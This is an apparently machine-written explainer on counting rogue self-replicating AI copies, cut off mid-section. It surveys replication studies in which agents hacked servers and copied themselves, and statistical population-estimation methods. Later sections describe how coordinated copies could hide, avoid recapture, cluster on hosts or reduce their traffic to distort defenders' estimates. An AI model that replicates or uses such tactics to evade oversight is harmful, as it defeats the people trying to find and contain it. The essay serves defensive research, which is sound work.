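# Counting rogue AI copies that hide their numbers

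## What is being counted, and how are unseen populations normally counted?

A rogue AI population is a group of AI systems that run outside the control of the people who built or deployed them and can start more systems like themselves. An AI model consists of a large file of numbers, called its weights, and the software that runs it. A system that gains access to a suitable computer can therefore install another working copy of the model there, and the new system can try to do the same elsewhere. Switching off the original doesn't stop the others. Defenders would have to find them, and would want to know how many there were to decide how much to spend on searching and when to stop.

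Nobody could list every hidden AI copy, just as a fisheries biologist can't list every fish in a lake. Biologists, epidemiologists and security researchers estimate the total size of a population from the part they can see. Their methods assume that individuals don't react to the count, or that they react in ways a model can describe. AI copies might not fit either assumption, because they could work out how the search operates and agree on a response.

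### How real the scenario is

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a self-sustaining AI population outside its developer's control. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, says that AI agents (systems that act through software tools) have already broken into other people's computers and broken out of their own containment, but that full escape remains hypothetical, though perhaps near. His running example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking skills, got past their restrictions and ran code on servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers have so far contained such incidents by switching the models off, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of TechCrunch reporting. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator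 in November, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that a superintelligence was behind them. The causes were a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

Laboratory tests give a better idea of what current systems could do. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, splits replication into four jobs: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, starting the model on new computers, and staying there for long periods. The team tested five leading models and judged that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded on many of the components. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when given ten attempts at each task.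 But RepliBench scored the tasks separately, so no model had to carry out the whole sequence.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), at Palisade Research, tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told an agent to hack a server, take its login credentials and install a working model there. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights) that runs on a single data-centre graphics processor, produced a responding replica in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse the task. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, but it was installing a Qwen model because it had no access to its own weights. In a separate trial, Qwen3.6-27B was given one prompt on a machine in Canada and copied itself to a server in the United States. That replica copied itself to Finland, and the next one to India, each time through a different security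 flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it.

Air and colleagues made the task easy. Each server had a single simple flaw, stored login credentials where the flaw would expose them, and had no defences such as a firewall or intrusion detection. The prompt named the target. On the open internet, an agent would first have to find machines that are powerful enough, reachable and exploitable. The researchers think this is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test it. They also did not test whether a model would try any of this unprompted. The UK institute has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations.

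The newest tests concern cheaper hardware. Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that models of up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) can do many of the individual steps of self-replication but make mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model, completed the sequence in simplified evaluations. According to a Czech account, Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, that demonstration targeted emulated devices with an unprotected debugging port, and Anthropic concedes that it has not publicly shown a replicator spreading among real consumer devices. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

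Outside experts disagreed about how seriously to take this. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was reasonable to consider and its likelihood unknown. Martin has a point that a test result is far from a crisis. Still, the ability of AI models to copy themselves in prepared settings is now well documented and has risen quickly. On Palisade's task, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36. There is no comparable evidence that a population of copies could sustain itself outside such settings.

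### What counts as one copy

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), a theoretical paper about the population size above which rogue agents would start to multiply, gives a usable rule for what to count. The unit is an active AI system, not a machine, process or API call (a request that a program sends to a model over a network). Copying weights, acquiring computing power or restarting a system adds to the population only if it produces one more active system that can help add others. A controller and its internal subagents count as one when they act as one system.

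A copy is one running AI system that can act and help start others, and the population size, N, is the number of copies running at a given time. The word "copy" is a little loose, because Crawley and Tanaka also let a population grow by recruiting AI systems that were already running, and these need not be duplicates.

The choice of unit can change the count enormously. Anthropic's researchers ran one copy of a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes, because no single box had enough memory. They then applied that ratio to Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one operator's command) that held more than 2 million devices at its peak. At 15 devices per copy, a network of that size could run about 133,000 copies, with the combined computing power of roughly 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, according to the Chinese account in 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*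 (2026). All three figures are fair descriptions of the same network, and which one to use depends on the purpose. Someone planning to clean the devices needs the number of devices, while someone worried about how much thinking the population can do needs its total computing power.

Part of the dispute over Anthropic's tests is also about what to count. In four of five trials, GLM-5.2 installed a different, 8-billion-parameter model on all eight devices of an isolated network, and in the other trial on seven. Critics say the experiments do not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Under Crawley and Tanaka's rule, N at the end of a fully successful trial was nine if the installed models could help with further spreading, and one if they could not and GLM-5.2 did all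 the work.

Palisade's success rates need similar care. Air and colleagues counted a run as a success once the new model answered requests, whether or not it could go on to attack another server. By that criterion, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the largest of their open-weight models, succeeded in 9 of 47 runs. In a variant where the run also had to launch the new system against the next target, it succeeded in 2 of 32. These samples are too small to establish that the stricter criterion lowers the rate, but that criterion comes much closer to measuring copies.

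### Visibility and the three families of method

Call one round of searching that yields a list of copies found a sweep, and call the probability that a given copy is found in a given sweep its visibility. If all copies have the same visibility, then

expected number found = N × visibility.

A sweep that finds 200 copies is equally consistent with a population of 1,000 at a visibility of 0.2, 400 at 0.5, or 20,000 at 0.01. A single list cannot determine both population and visibility, so every counting method needs another way to get the visibility.

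Guessing how visible AI copies are is unreliable, because opposite answers are plausible for different networks. An expert in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expects that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would generate a lot of suspicious traffic, which suggests that copies would be easy to notice. Air and colleagues point out that large model transfers are routine wherever people work with AI, which suggests the opposite.

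One family of methods estimates a total by scaling up the count from a sample. Suppose 1,000 copies are spread across many servers, and investigators inspect a random tenth of the servers. Those servers hold about 100 copies, and if an inspection detects one in five of the copies present, the investigators find about 20. The overall visibility, meaning the share of all copies they expect to find, is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so they divide 20 by 0.02 to get an estimate of 1,000. They know the fraction of servers inspected exactly because they chose it, but they have to get the detection rate from outside the survey, for instance from a trial in which colleagues install harmless test copies and see how many the inspectors detect.

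A second family of methods divides total traffic by traffic per individual. Wildlife surveyors do this with dung: they estimate how much lies in a forest and divide by what one elephant leaves. If rogue copies together sent 50,000 requests an hour to some service, and a copy under observation sent 50, the estimate would be 1,000 copies. Investigators don't need a list of individuals, but they must be able to tell the copies' traffic from everyone else's, and the copy they observed must be typical. The type of traffic also determines what the estimate counts. Installing Qwen3.5-122B-A10B moves about 119 gigabytes, so 11.9 terabytes of such transfers would point to about 100 installations over the period measured, but investigators still wouldn't know how many copies were running.

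Mark–recapture, the third family of methods, estimates visibility from the data themselves by comparing two or more lists of the individuals found. Its simplest formula is named after Frederick Lincoln, who applied it to ringed ducks in North America, and C. G. Johannes Petersen, who marked plaice in Denmark in the 1890s.

Take 1,000 copies again and two independent sweeps, each at a visibility of 0.2. The first sweep finds 200. The searchers record something that identifies each copy and leave it running. The second sweep also finds 200, and because it picks up one copy in five regardless of history, 40 of those are already on the first list. The searchers know neither N nor the visibility, but they can reason backwards. The second sweep found 40 of the 200 copies they already knew about, so it finds about a fifth of what is there. It found 200 in all, and 200 is a fifth of 1,000. Writing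 n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the lists, m for the overlap, and N̂ for the estimate as opposed to the true number N:

N̂ = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (200 × 200) / 40 = 1,000

The overlap of 40 is an average. With this population and these lists, the overlap will vary by chance but nearly always fall between 30 and 50, which gives estimates from 1,333 down to 800. Higher visibility or more sweeps narrow the range.

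The Lincoln–Petersen formula rests on four assumptions, and rogue copies strain each of them even before they try to hide.

The formula assumes a closed population, meaning that no copies start or stop between the sweeps. Palisade's replications took 30 to 60 minutes each, and Zhou and Freeman think a replicator on household devices might double its numbers in days, so the sweeps would have to be close together. If copies only start between sweeps, the formula gives the population at the second sweep. If they only stop, and do so at random, it gives the population at the first. If both happen, it overestimates both populations. Defenders who shut down every copy they find also break this assumption, so they would use a depletion estimate, which infers N from how fast removals fall off. For example, if the first sweep finds and removes 200 of the 1,000 copies, the next finds 160 of the remaining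 800. Removing 200 copies reduced the number found by 40, so the visibility is 40/200, or 0.2, and the original population was 200/0.2, or 1,000.

Every copy must also be equally likely to be found in a given sweep. If some run on closely monitored company servers and others on neglected household devices, both sweeps will tend to find the monitored ones, so the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The estimate will also be too low if the sweeps are not independent, for example because two security firms use the same feed of suspicious addresses.

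Finally, the searchers must recognise a copy they have seen before. Copies of one model have identical weights, so the weights can't be used to tell them apart, and a copy's address changes when it moves to another machine. If the searchers missed half of the 40 matches, they would estimate 200 × 200 / 20 = 2,000 copies instead of 1,000. Each of Palisade's replicas had its own file paths and start-up scripts, which might serve as a mark.

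### Passive, wary and coordinated targets

How badly these assumptions fail depends on how the target responds to the search. A passive target may be very hard to find, but it does not change its visibility to affect the count. For example, a plaice lies buried in sand whether or not anyone is estimating the stock. Statisticians can deal with this by sweeping more often or by estimating visibility separately for each group.

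An individually wary target reacts to its own experience. A mouse that has spent a night in a trap, for example, may avoid traps afterwards. Suppose a first sweep finds 200 of 1,000 copies, and each copy becomes half as likely to be found again. The second sweep then finds 160 of the 800 unknown copies but only 20 of the 200 known ones, and the formula gives 200 × 180 / 20 = 1,800, nearly double the true number. Biologists correct for this by setting aside the repeat finds and applying the depletion calculation to first finds only. Here those are 200 and then 160, which gives 1,000. The correction works because the 800 copies missed by the first sweep had no experience of being found, so they were as likely to be found in the second sweep as in the first.

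Coordinated concealment means that copies decide together how visible each will be, so that the count comes out wrong. Not all of them need to hide, since a wrong estimate may require some to be seen. A copy that has never been found can also change its behaviour because of what happened to another copy, so searchers can no longer assume that a copy found for the first time had learned nothing from earlier sweeps.

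## Why does mark–recapture fail when the copies choose when to be seen?

The Lincoln–Petersen formula recovered the true total of 1,000 copies when every copy kept a visibility of 0.2. If the copies control their own visibility, the same 1,000 can produce lists that give very different estimates.

Suppose 900 of them stay out of both sweeps and the other 100 remain visible at 0.8. Each sweep finds 80 copies, and 64 appear on both lists:

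N̂ = (80 × 80) / 64 = 100

In this "hiding case", the formula correctly estimates the number of visible copies at 100, and the other 900 have no effect on the estimate.

Now suppose that all 1,000 copies start at 0.2, but those on the first list drop to 0.02 afterwards. The first sweep finds 200. The second finds 160 of the 800 unknown copies and only 4 of the 200 known ones:

N̂ = (200 × 164) / 4 = 8,200

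This is the shy case. The two estimates differ by a factor of 82, although N was 1,000 both times. Defenders can't fix this with a safety margin, such as doubling every estimate, because the copies' behaviour determines whether the estimate is too low or too high.

### Why the confidence interval does not help

Searchers usually report an estimate with a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation in the data. In the hiding case, the 95% interval is about 100 plus or minus 5. In the shy case it is much wider, roughly 3,200 to 30,000, because chance could easily have made the overlap 2 or 8 instead of 4. Neither range contains 1,000. The hiding case even looks like an excellent search, since four-fifths of the copies on each list are also on the other.

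Longer lists narrow the interval around the wrong number. If 100,000 copies behaved as in the shy case, the sweeps would find 20,000 and 16,400, with 400 in common. The estimate would be 820,000, with an interval of about 740,000 to 900,000. The interval accounts only for random variation and assumes that being on the first list doesn't affect a copy's chance of being on the second.

The interval has another problem if the copies act together. When 1,000 copies each have a 0.2 probability of being visible, independently, a sweep will nearly always find between 175 and 225 of them. If one shared decision instead makes all 1,000 visible with probability 0.2 and otherwise hides them all, each copy's probability of being visible is still 0.2, but a sweep finds either 1,000 copies or none. The sweep then gives the searchers only one independent observation, however many copies there are.

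Partial coordination matters too. If p is the visibility and ρ the correlation between any two copies (0 when they are independent, 1 when they always do the same thing), then

variance of the number found = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ].

With 1,000 copies and a correlation of only 0.01 between them, the variance is 11 times what it would be if the copies were independent. The 1,000 copies then provide about as much information about visibility as 91 independent ones, and a range calculated in the usual way is less than a third as wide as it should be. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) point out in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that the standard statistical model for several lists does not allow for correlation between individuals. Searchers could look for this correlation by running many sweeps and checking whether the length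 of the list varies widely, though changes in their own effort would also make it vary.

### Models of copies that react to being found

Statisticians describe wary individuals with a behavioural-response model, which gives known individuals a different visibility from unknown ones. *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) describes the usual version, in which a known individual is φ times as visible as an unknown one. Individuals with φ below 1 are "recapture averse". In the shy case, φ is 0.02/0.2, or 0.1.

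If the searchers knew φ, they could correct the estimate. The second sweep found 4 of the 200 known copies, so known copies have a visibility of 0.02 and unknown ones a visibility of 0.02/φ. Dividing the 160 new finds by 0.02/φ gives 8,000 × φ copies that were not on the first list, so

N̂ = 200 + 8,000 × φ.

At φ = 0.1 this gives the true 1,000. At φ = 0.5 it gives 4,200, and at φ = 1 (no reaction) it gives the Lincoln–Petersen answer of 8,200. All three fit the two lists perfectly. The searchers have three numbers (196 copies on the first list only, 160 on the second only, 4 on both) and four unknowns: N, φ, and the visibility of unknown copies in each of the two sweeps. N is not identifiable, so even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it. *On the Population Size Estimation from Dual-record System* (2015) notes this problem with the model.

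The depletion calculation on first finds removes one unknown by assuming that copies not yet found are as visible in the second sweep as in the first. It gives 1,000 here for any value of φ, so the model still works even when copies react very strongly, provided each copy reacts only to its own experience.

Coordinated copies don't have to meet that condition. Suppose the 800 copies missed by the first sweep learn of it and raise their visibility from 0.20 to 0.24. The second sweep finds 192 new copies, and the estimate becomes 200² / (200 − 192) = 5,000. If they lower their visibility to 0.05 instead, the sweep finds 40 new copies and the estimate is 250. With further sweeps, the searchers could check whether new finds fall off at a steady rate, but the copies could arrange that too. New finds of 200, 40, 8 and 2 would fit a population of 250 at a visibility of 0.8 very well, even if another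 750 copies were still hidden.

### Models of copies that differ from one another

In the hiding case, the copies don't react to anything and differ only in visibility. Biologists often encounter milder versions of this. *Probit models for capture-recapture data subject to imperfect detection* (2014), which re-examines a count of black bears in Michigan, describes such differences as a common cause of underestimates of abundance.

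Heterogeneity models try to correct for this. The searchers run several sweeps and record how many copies they found once, twice, three times and so on. They assume that the copies' visibility follows a distribution from some family, pick the member that best fits the record, and use it to estimate how many copies they never found. This can work well if there are two kinds of copy, one easy to find and the other moderately hard.

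William Link, a statistician at the US Geological Survey, argued in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (2003) that reasonable models could predict essentially identical observations from populations of very different sizes. He published his clearest example three years later, and Farcomeni and Tardella illustrated it with convenient population sizes in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (2012).

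Population A has 256 members. Three-quarters of them have a visibility of 0.25 and the rest have a visibility of 0.75. Population B has 384 members whose visibility varies smoothly, with many close to zero and progressively fewer at higher values (a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and 3/2). Four sweeps of each give these expected results:

| Number of sweeps that find an individual | Population A | Population B |
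|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 84 |
| 2 | 54 | 54 |
| 3 | 36 | 36 |
| 4 | 21 | 21 |
| 0 (never found) | 61 | 189 |
| Total | 256 | 384 |

The match is exact, whichever sweeps one compares. In both populations, an average sweep finds 96 individuals, any two sweeps share 48, any three share 30, and all four share 21. The searchers can learn only these overlaps, so they can't tell the populations apart, even though B is 50% larger than A. Multiplying both populations by a thousand would make the overlaps much more precise but wouldn't help the searchers tell which population is there.

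In one of several replies to Link's argument, *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006) proved that N is identifiable once the analyst commits to certain families of distributions. For example, four sweeps are enough if the population consists of two groups, and three are enough if visibility follows a beta distribution. Link answered with the example of A and B, where an analyst who assumes two groups estimates N as 256, one who assumes a beta distribution estimates it as 384, and the data give no reason to prefer either family. He also argued that methods without a named family don't avoid the problem, because they too make assumptions, which are harder to see.

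Farcomeni and Tardella got a little extra information from the total number of individuals found. This total averages 195 in both populations but varies slightly more between surveys of population B. In their simulations, a test based on this difference recognised population B in 41% of surveys and population A in 76%. Guessing would be right half the time, so the test is only a little better, and Farcomeni and Tardella don't claim that anyone could safely use it to choose between the two populations.

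Mark–recapture can fail even when every individual could be found. In *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, Link (2004) constructed two populations in which every individual has at least a 5% chance of being found at least once in six sweeps. The two populations produce the same data, but for every 100 individuals found, one has about 15 unfound and the other about 22. In another of his examples, with five sweeps, two common model families fit almost equally well but imply 83 and 156 unfound individuals per 100 found.

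The errors have no upper limit if enough of the population is nearly invisible. Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, showed that the expected squared error of a natural estimator can be infinite, even if searchers knew each found individual's chance of appearing on a list. This happens when those chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which doesn't seem unusual. They suggest estimating only the part of the population with a reasonable chance of being found.

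Biologists can sometimes manage despite these problems. Link advises them to look for the causes of the differences in visibility, such as age or habitat, and account for those directly. There is also no reason for a fish population to have the one distribution that would mislead the biologist. To show what could happen "if nature is perverse", Link uses a distribution built so that up to nine sweeps produce exactly the data that an even spread of visibilities would produce. After nine sweeps, an analyst who assumes the even spread will put the number unfound at 58% of its true value. Copies that set their visibility jointly could deliberately choose such a distribution if they knew which model the searchers used. Accounting for the causes of the differences could also fail, because two copies that are alike in every recorded respect could still have different visibilities.

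### When Chao's lower bound holds

Link concluded that, without strong assumptions, the individuals found tell us essentially nothing about how many remain. Mao (2008), in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*, called this over-pessimistic, because the data can still support a minimum. The best-known minimum comes from the statistician Anne Chao. With T sweeps, n different copies found, f₁ of them found exactly once and f₂ found exactly twice, her bound is

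N ≥ n + [(T − 1) / (2T)] × (f₁² / f₂).

With many sweeps, (T − 1)/T is close to 1 and the bound is approximately n + f₁² / (2f₂), which is the form *Performance of capture-recapture population size estimators under covariate information* (2023) gives.

Copies found once are the best available guide to copies never found. If every copy were equally visible, the number found once and the number found twice would together determine the expected number never found. Differences in visibility can only raise that number, because they add hard-to-find copies that rarely reach the list. The calculation therefore gives a minimum whatever the distribution of visibility. In Link's example, the minimum is 195 + (3/8) × (84² / 54) = 244, which holds for both A and B. Mao describes how to compute the highest valid minimum, which for these data is 256.

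The lists can't set a maximum to match the minimum. Farcomeni and Tardella explain that adding any number of individuals with zero visibility leaves the pattern of repeat finds among those on the lists unchanged. Even with everyone visible, Mao fitted two-group models to a real data set in which 187 people appeared on one list, 56 on two and 28 on three, and got an exact fit with anything from 209 to 297 people missing from the lists. *Estimating the number of classes* (Mao and Lindsay, 2007) reached a similar conclusion about counting species or other classes, where a valid confidence interval has to be one-sided. Any upper limit on the number of rogue copies would therefore come from the analyst's model.

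How does the bound do against copies that choose their visibility? In the hiding case there are two sweeps, 96 different copies found, 32 of them once and 64 twice. The bound is 96 + (1/4) × (32² / 64) = 100. That is true, since N is at least 100, but it is a tenth of the real number. In the shy case the searchers find 360 different copies, 356 of them once and 4 twice, and the bound is

360 + (1/4) × (356² / 4) = 8,281.

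The supposed minimum is more than eight times the true population. Chao's argument holds only if each copy stays equally visible from sweep to sweep, or at least does not become harder to find after it has been found. Copies that go quiet after one sighting raise f₁, the number seen exactly once, and lower f₂, the number seen exactly twice. A huge unseen population would produce the same pattern. So would searchers who fail to recognise copies they have already listed, even if no copy goes quiet.

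One-inflation is an excess of individuals found exactly once. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) develop a test and a correction for it in *Semiparametric empirical likelihood inference for abundance from one-inflated capture–recapture data*. They assume that some fraction of the population is always found exactly once, while the number of times everyone else is found follows a binomial or Poisson distribution. They use the frequencies of two, three and more finds to estimate how many single finds to expect, and treat the rest as excess. This is an improvement when the excess has a stable cause, and they apply it to birds in Hong Kong and drug users in Bangkok. However, it still depends on repeat finds following the assumed distribution, and coordinated copies would also control how often they are found again.

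Hiding and shyness can occur together, and then nobody can tell whether the estimate is too high or too low. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 copies stay hidden and the other 1,000 behave as in the shy case. The lists will again hold 200 and 164 copies, with 4 in common. Chao's formula will again give 8,281, which is now a valid minimum because the true total is 10,000. To rely on that bound, defenders would need evidence that copies don't become harder to find after being found, and the lists don't provide it.

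### The unobserved cell

Two sweeps divide the copies into four groups: those found by both sweeps, by only the first, by only the second, or by neither. Searchers can count the first three groups. The Lincoln–Petersen formula estimates the fourth by assuming that the two lists are independent, then multiplying the two "only" counts and dividing by the "both" count. This gives 16 × 16 / 64 = 4 in the hiding case, where the true number is 904, and 196 × 160 / 4 = 7,840 in the shy case, where the true number is 640.

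Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues argue that the basic problem is the need for an identifying assumption, a rule for estimating the unobserved cell from the visible ones. Every method needs one, and no amount of data can test it, because the data come only from the visible cells. Two models can fit those cells identically and give arbitrarily different totals. Fienberg, whose 1972 work brought log-linear models into the field, conceded, "We have no way of checking this assumption." According to *drpop* (2021), two lists without such an assumption are no more informative about the unseen population than one.

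Adding lists allows a weaker assumption. A log-linear model describes the logarithm of each cell's probability as a sum of terms, one for each list, each pair of lists, each trio, and so on. K lists give 2ᴷ cells, and therefore 2ᴷ parameters, but only 2ᴷ − 1 cells contain data. Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024), in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, explain that analysts usually remove the extra parameter by setting the highest-order term to zero. With three lists, this means assuming that the association between any two lists is equally strong among copies on the third list and copies missing from it.

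This can repair a good deal of damage. Suppose two security firms share some of their leads, so that each finds 200 of 1,000 copies and 100 appear on both lists. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 200 × 200 / 100 = 400. A third, independent team then finds a fifth of the copies in every cell, including 140 that neither firm had. The three-list model puts the unobserved cell at

Multiplying the number of copies found by all three lists by the three "one list only" counts, then dividing by the product of the three "exactly two lists" counts, gives (20 × 80 × 80 × 140) / (80 × 20 × 20) = 560.

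Adding the 440 copies found gives 1,000. The model has absorbed the firms' shared leads without anyone having to measure them.

Adding a third list doesn't account for copies that avoid all three. In the hiding case, a third sweep can find only the same visible copies, each with probability 0.8, so the estimate is still 100. A tenth sweep wouldn't change it either. More lists also make the assumption behind the estimate harder to judge. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues note that with four lists the assumption concerns ratios of odds ratios, and few analysts could say whether it is plausible for their data.

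Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues' reanalysis of deaths in the 1999 Kosovo war shows how much the estimate can depend on the assumption chosen. Four organisations' lists together contained 4,400 different civilians killed. Setting the highest-order term to zero gave an estimate of 16,941 deaths, with a 95% interval from 5,304 to 28,579. Assuming instead that two of the lists, compiled by the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch, were independent gave 9,691, with an interval from 8,074 to 11,308. There is no way to choose between the two assumptions from the data alone. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues preferred independence because both organisations had interviewed refugees across similar areas, and neither had tried to include or exclude the other's witnesses. They also tested how some dependence between the lists would change the result. If the odds of appearing on the Bar Association's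 list were 30% lower for people missing from the Human Rights Watch list than for people on it, the estimate would rise to 12,942.

### A list that the copies cannot influence

Statisticians could fairly reply that only some of the lists need to have limited dependence on one another. Dulce Rubio and Kennedy prove that this is enough if the limit holds, after allowing for recorded traits, among the individuals that the remaining lists missed. The remaining lists can depend on one another in any way.

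The hiding case shows how powerful this is. Leave the first sweep as it was, so that it lists 80 of the 100 visible copies and none of the 900 hidden ones. For the second sweep, use a method that the copies can't influence and that finds any copy with a probability of 0.1. It finds 100 of the 1,000, and 8 of those are already on the list:

N̂ = (80 × 100) / 8 = 1,000

The copies' avoidance of the first sweep does not bias the estimate, because the second sweep samples listed and unlisted copies at the same rate. With an overlap of only 8, chance alone would still give an interval of roughly 500 to 2,300. Coordination among the copies also matters less if the searchers choose at random which copies to examine, because the copies can't synchronise the searchers' choices.

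The order of the sweeps matters. If the first sweep uses the method that copies can't influence and finds 200, and those 200 then avoid an ordinary second sweep, this is the shy case again and the estimate is 8,200. The sweep that copies can't influence therefore has to come last, unless the copies don't learn which of them it found.

The second list also has to cover every machine where copies run. If 900 hidden copies are on machines outside its range, it finds 10 of the remaining 100, 8 of which are among the 80 on the first list, and the estimate is again 80 × 10 / 8 = 100. *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (Cheng, Eck and Crawford, 2019) distinguishes methods that rely on random sampling with known or estimable probabilities from methods that rely on assumptions about how the hidden individuals are arranged. A list that copies can't influence would bring mark–recapture much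 closer to the first kind, but only for the machines that searchers can sample.

So the reply is correct, but defenders must meet a demanding condition. In Kosovo, the argument that the lists were independent concerned only the interviewers and their witnesses, since the dead could not decide which organisation would record them. A similar argument about rogue copies would have to show that the copies could neither detect the search nor move out of its reach. It would need evidence about how the search works rather than the overlap between lists. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues say analysts should produce no estimate when they can't justify an identifying assumption.

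## Why do sampling and traffic counts fail, and what did botnets show?

Mark–recapture goes wrong when copies control the overlap between two lists. Sampling and traffic counts don't need that overlap, but they rely on a conversion factor, which is either the share of copies that an inspection reveals or the amount of traffic that one copy produces. Searchers usually base that factor on copies they have already caught. If the copies still at large behave differently, the estimate will be wrong in the same proportion as the factor.

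### Errors in sampling

Suppose searchers inspect a random fraction f of all hosts (machines that could run a copy) and find c copies. If they believe that an inspection reveals a share d of the copies present, they estimate

N̂ = c / (f × d).

If they inspect 1% of hosts, find 3 copies and assume that an inspection reveals every copy, the estimate is 3 / 0.01 = 300. If an inspection reveals only one copy in twenty, the same 3 finds point to 6,000. Averaged over many surveys,

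N̂ / N = true detection rate / assumed detection rate,

so searchers who assume perfect inspections when the true rate is 0.05 will report a twentieth of the population. With so few finds, chance matters too. The 95% interval runs from about 62 to 877 copies on the first assumption and from about 1,240 to 17,500 on the second. Inspecting more hosts would narrow both ranges without showing which one to believe.

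Finding no copies has the same weakness. If a 1% sample finds none and inspections are perfect, searchers can be 95% confident that there are fewer than about 300 copies. If inspections miss 19 of every 20 copies, that limit rises to about 6,000.

Searchers could measure the detection rate by putting captured copies on test machines and inspecting those. Whether this works depends on why inspections miss so many. If an inspection has a 5% chance of revealing any copy, it will do no better on the test machines, and the searchers will get the right factor. But perhaps inspections always reveal 5% of the copies and never reveal the other 95%. Every captured copy then belongs to the first group, the tests reveal all of them, and the searchers confidently report 300. More generally, when copies differ in visibility, the average visibility of the caught ones is

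mean visibility + (variance of visibility / mean visibility).

If half the copies have a visibility of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the average visibility is 0.5, but the average among caught copies is 0.82. Searchers who use the higher figure will estimate the total at 61% of N. Harmless test copies don't solve this either, because they hide only as well as their builders know how to hide them.

Choosing hosts at random helps, since copies can't avoid an inspection they can't predict. Over many surveys, the estimates will average out to the true number, but copies can make any single estimate far less accurate by clustering on a few hosts. If 300 copies run on 300 different hosts, a 1% sample of hosts will usually find between one and six of them. If they run on three hosts with 100 copies each, the sample will miss all three hosts 97% of the time, giving an estimate of zero. Most of the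 remaining surveys will hit one host and give an estimate of 10,000.

Searchers also have to convert whatever they sample into a number of copies. For *My Botnet is Bigger than Yours (Maybe, Better than Yours)* (2007), Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues probed 800,000 DNS servers, which look up internet addresses for the computers in a network. They found signs of at least one botnet infection among the computers using 11% of the servers. This matched a popular guess that 11% of the internet's computers were bots (hijacked machines belonging to a botnet), but Rajab and colleagues rejected the comparison because that share doesn't show how many bots used each server.

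### Errors in traffic counts

The traffic method divides the total volume of traffic, V, by an assumed rate per copy, r:

N̂ = V / r.

If all copies together send 50,000 requests an hour and a captured copy sends 100, the estimate is 500. If the average copy sends only 5, the true number is 10,000. The error is again a ratio:

N̂ / N = true average rate per copy / assumed rate per copy.

The estimate falls in proportion to the share of the copies' traffic that searchers fail to recognise, and rises if they mistake other people's traffic for the copies'.

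Captured copies are likely to be unusually busy, because traffic is one way searchers find them. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 copies send 100 requests an hour each and the other 9,900 send about 4. The total is still 50,000 requests an hour. Searchers who catch only busy copies will divide 50,000 by 100 and estimate 500 copies, even though they measured both the total and the captured copies correctly.

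It is also hard to judge progress from traffic counts. If traffic falls by 90% after a clean-up, defenders may have removed 90% of the copies, or they may have removed none while each copy cut its traffic by 90%.

Rajab, Monrose and colleagues (2008), in *Peeking Through the Cloud*, tried a version of this on botnets. A bot has to look up its operator's server by name, and the local DNS server stores the answer for a fixed time, such as 15 minutes. The researchers repeatedly queried DNS servers to measure how long after each expiry some machine looked up the name again. Shorter gaps meant a higher rate of lookups, and they divided that rate by the rate for one machine to estimate the number of machines. In a trial on one department's network, the method estimated 93 users of Google's website and 30 of CNN's, when the true numbers were 104 and 26.

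The method did less well on botnets. Rajab and colleagues took the rate per bot, about one request every 6.4 hours, from the logs of 470 botnets they had infiltrated. They then tested the method on two botnets whose logs showed 12,700 and 10,690 members. It returned about 8,400 and 6,350, which are 34% and 41% too low. They blamed the constant turnover of bots and incomplete coverage of DNS servers, roughly half of which had not answered outsiders' queries properly. Neither cause involves concealment, but the rate per bot came entirely from botnets that outsiders had managed to join. If a botnet's members sent one request every 64 hours, the same calculation would return about a tenth as many bots as it would at the usual rate.

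### One individual with many identities, or many with one

Every method so far also assumes that searchers can tell individuals apart. What they usually count is identities, such as IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections to the internet) or identifiers that a program generates for itself. If each individual uses k identities during the count, and s individuals share each identity, then

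number of identities = N × k / s.

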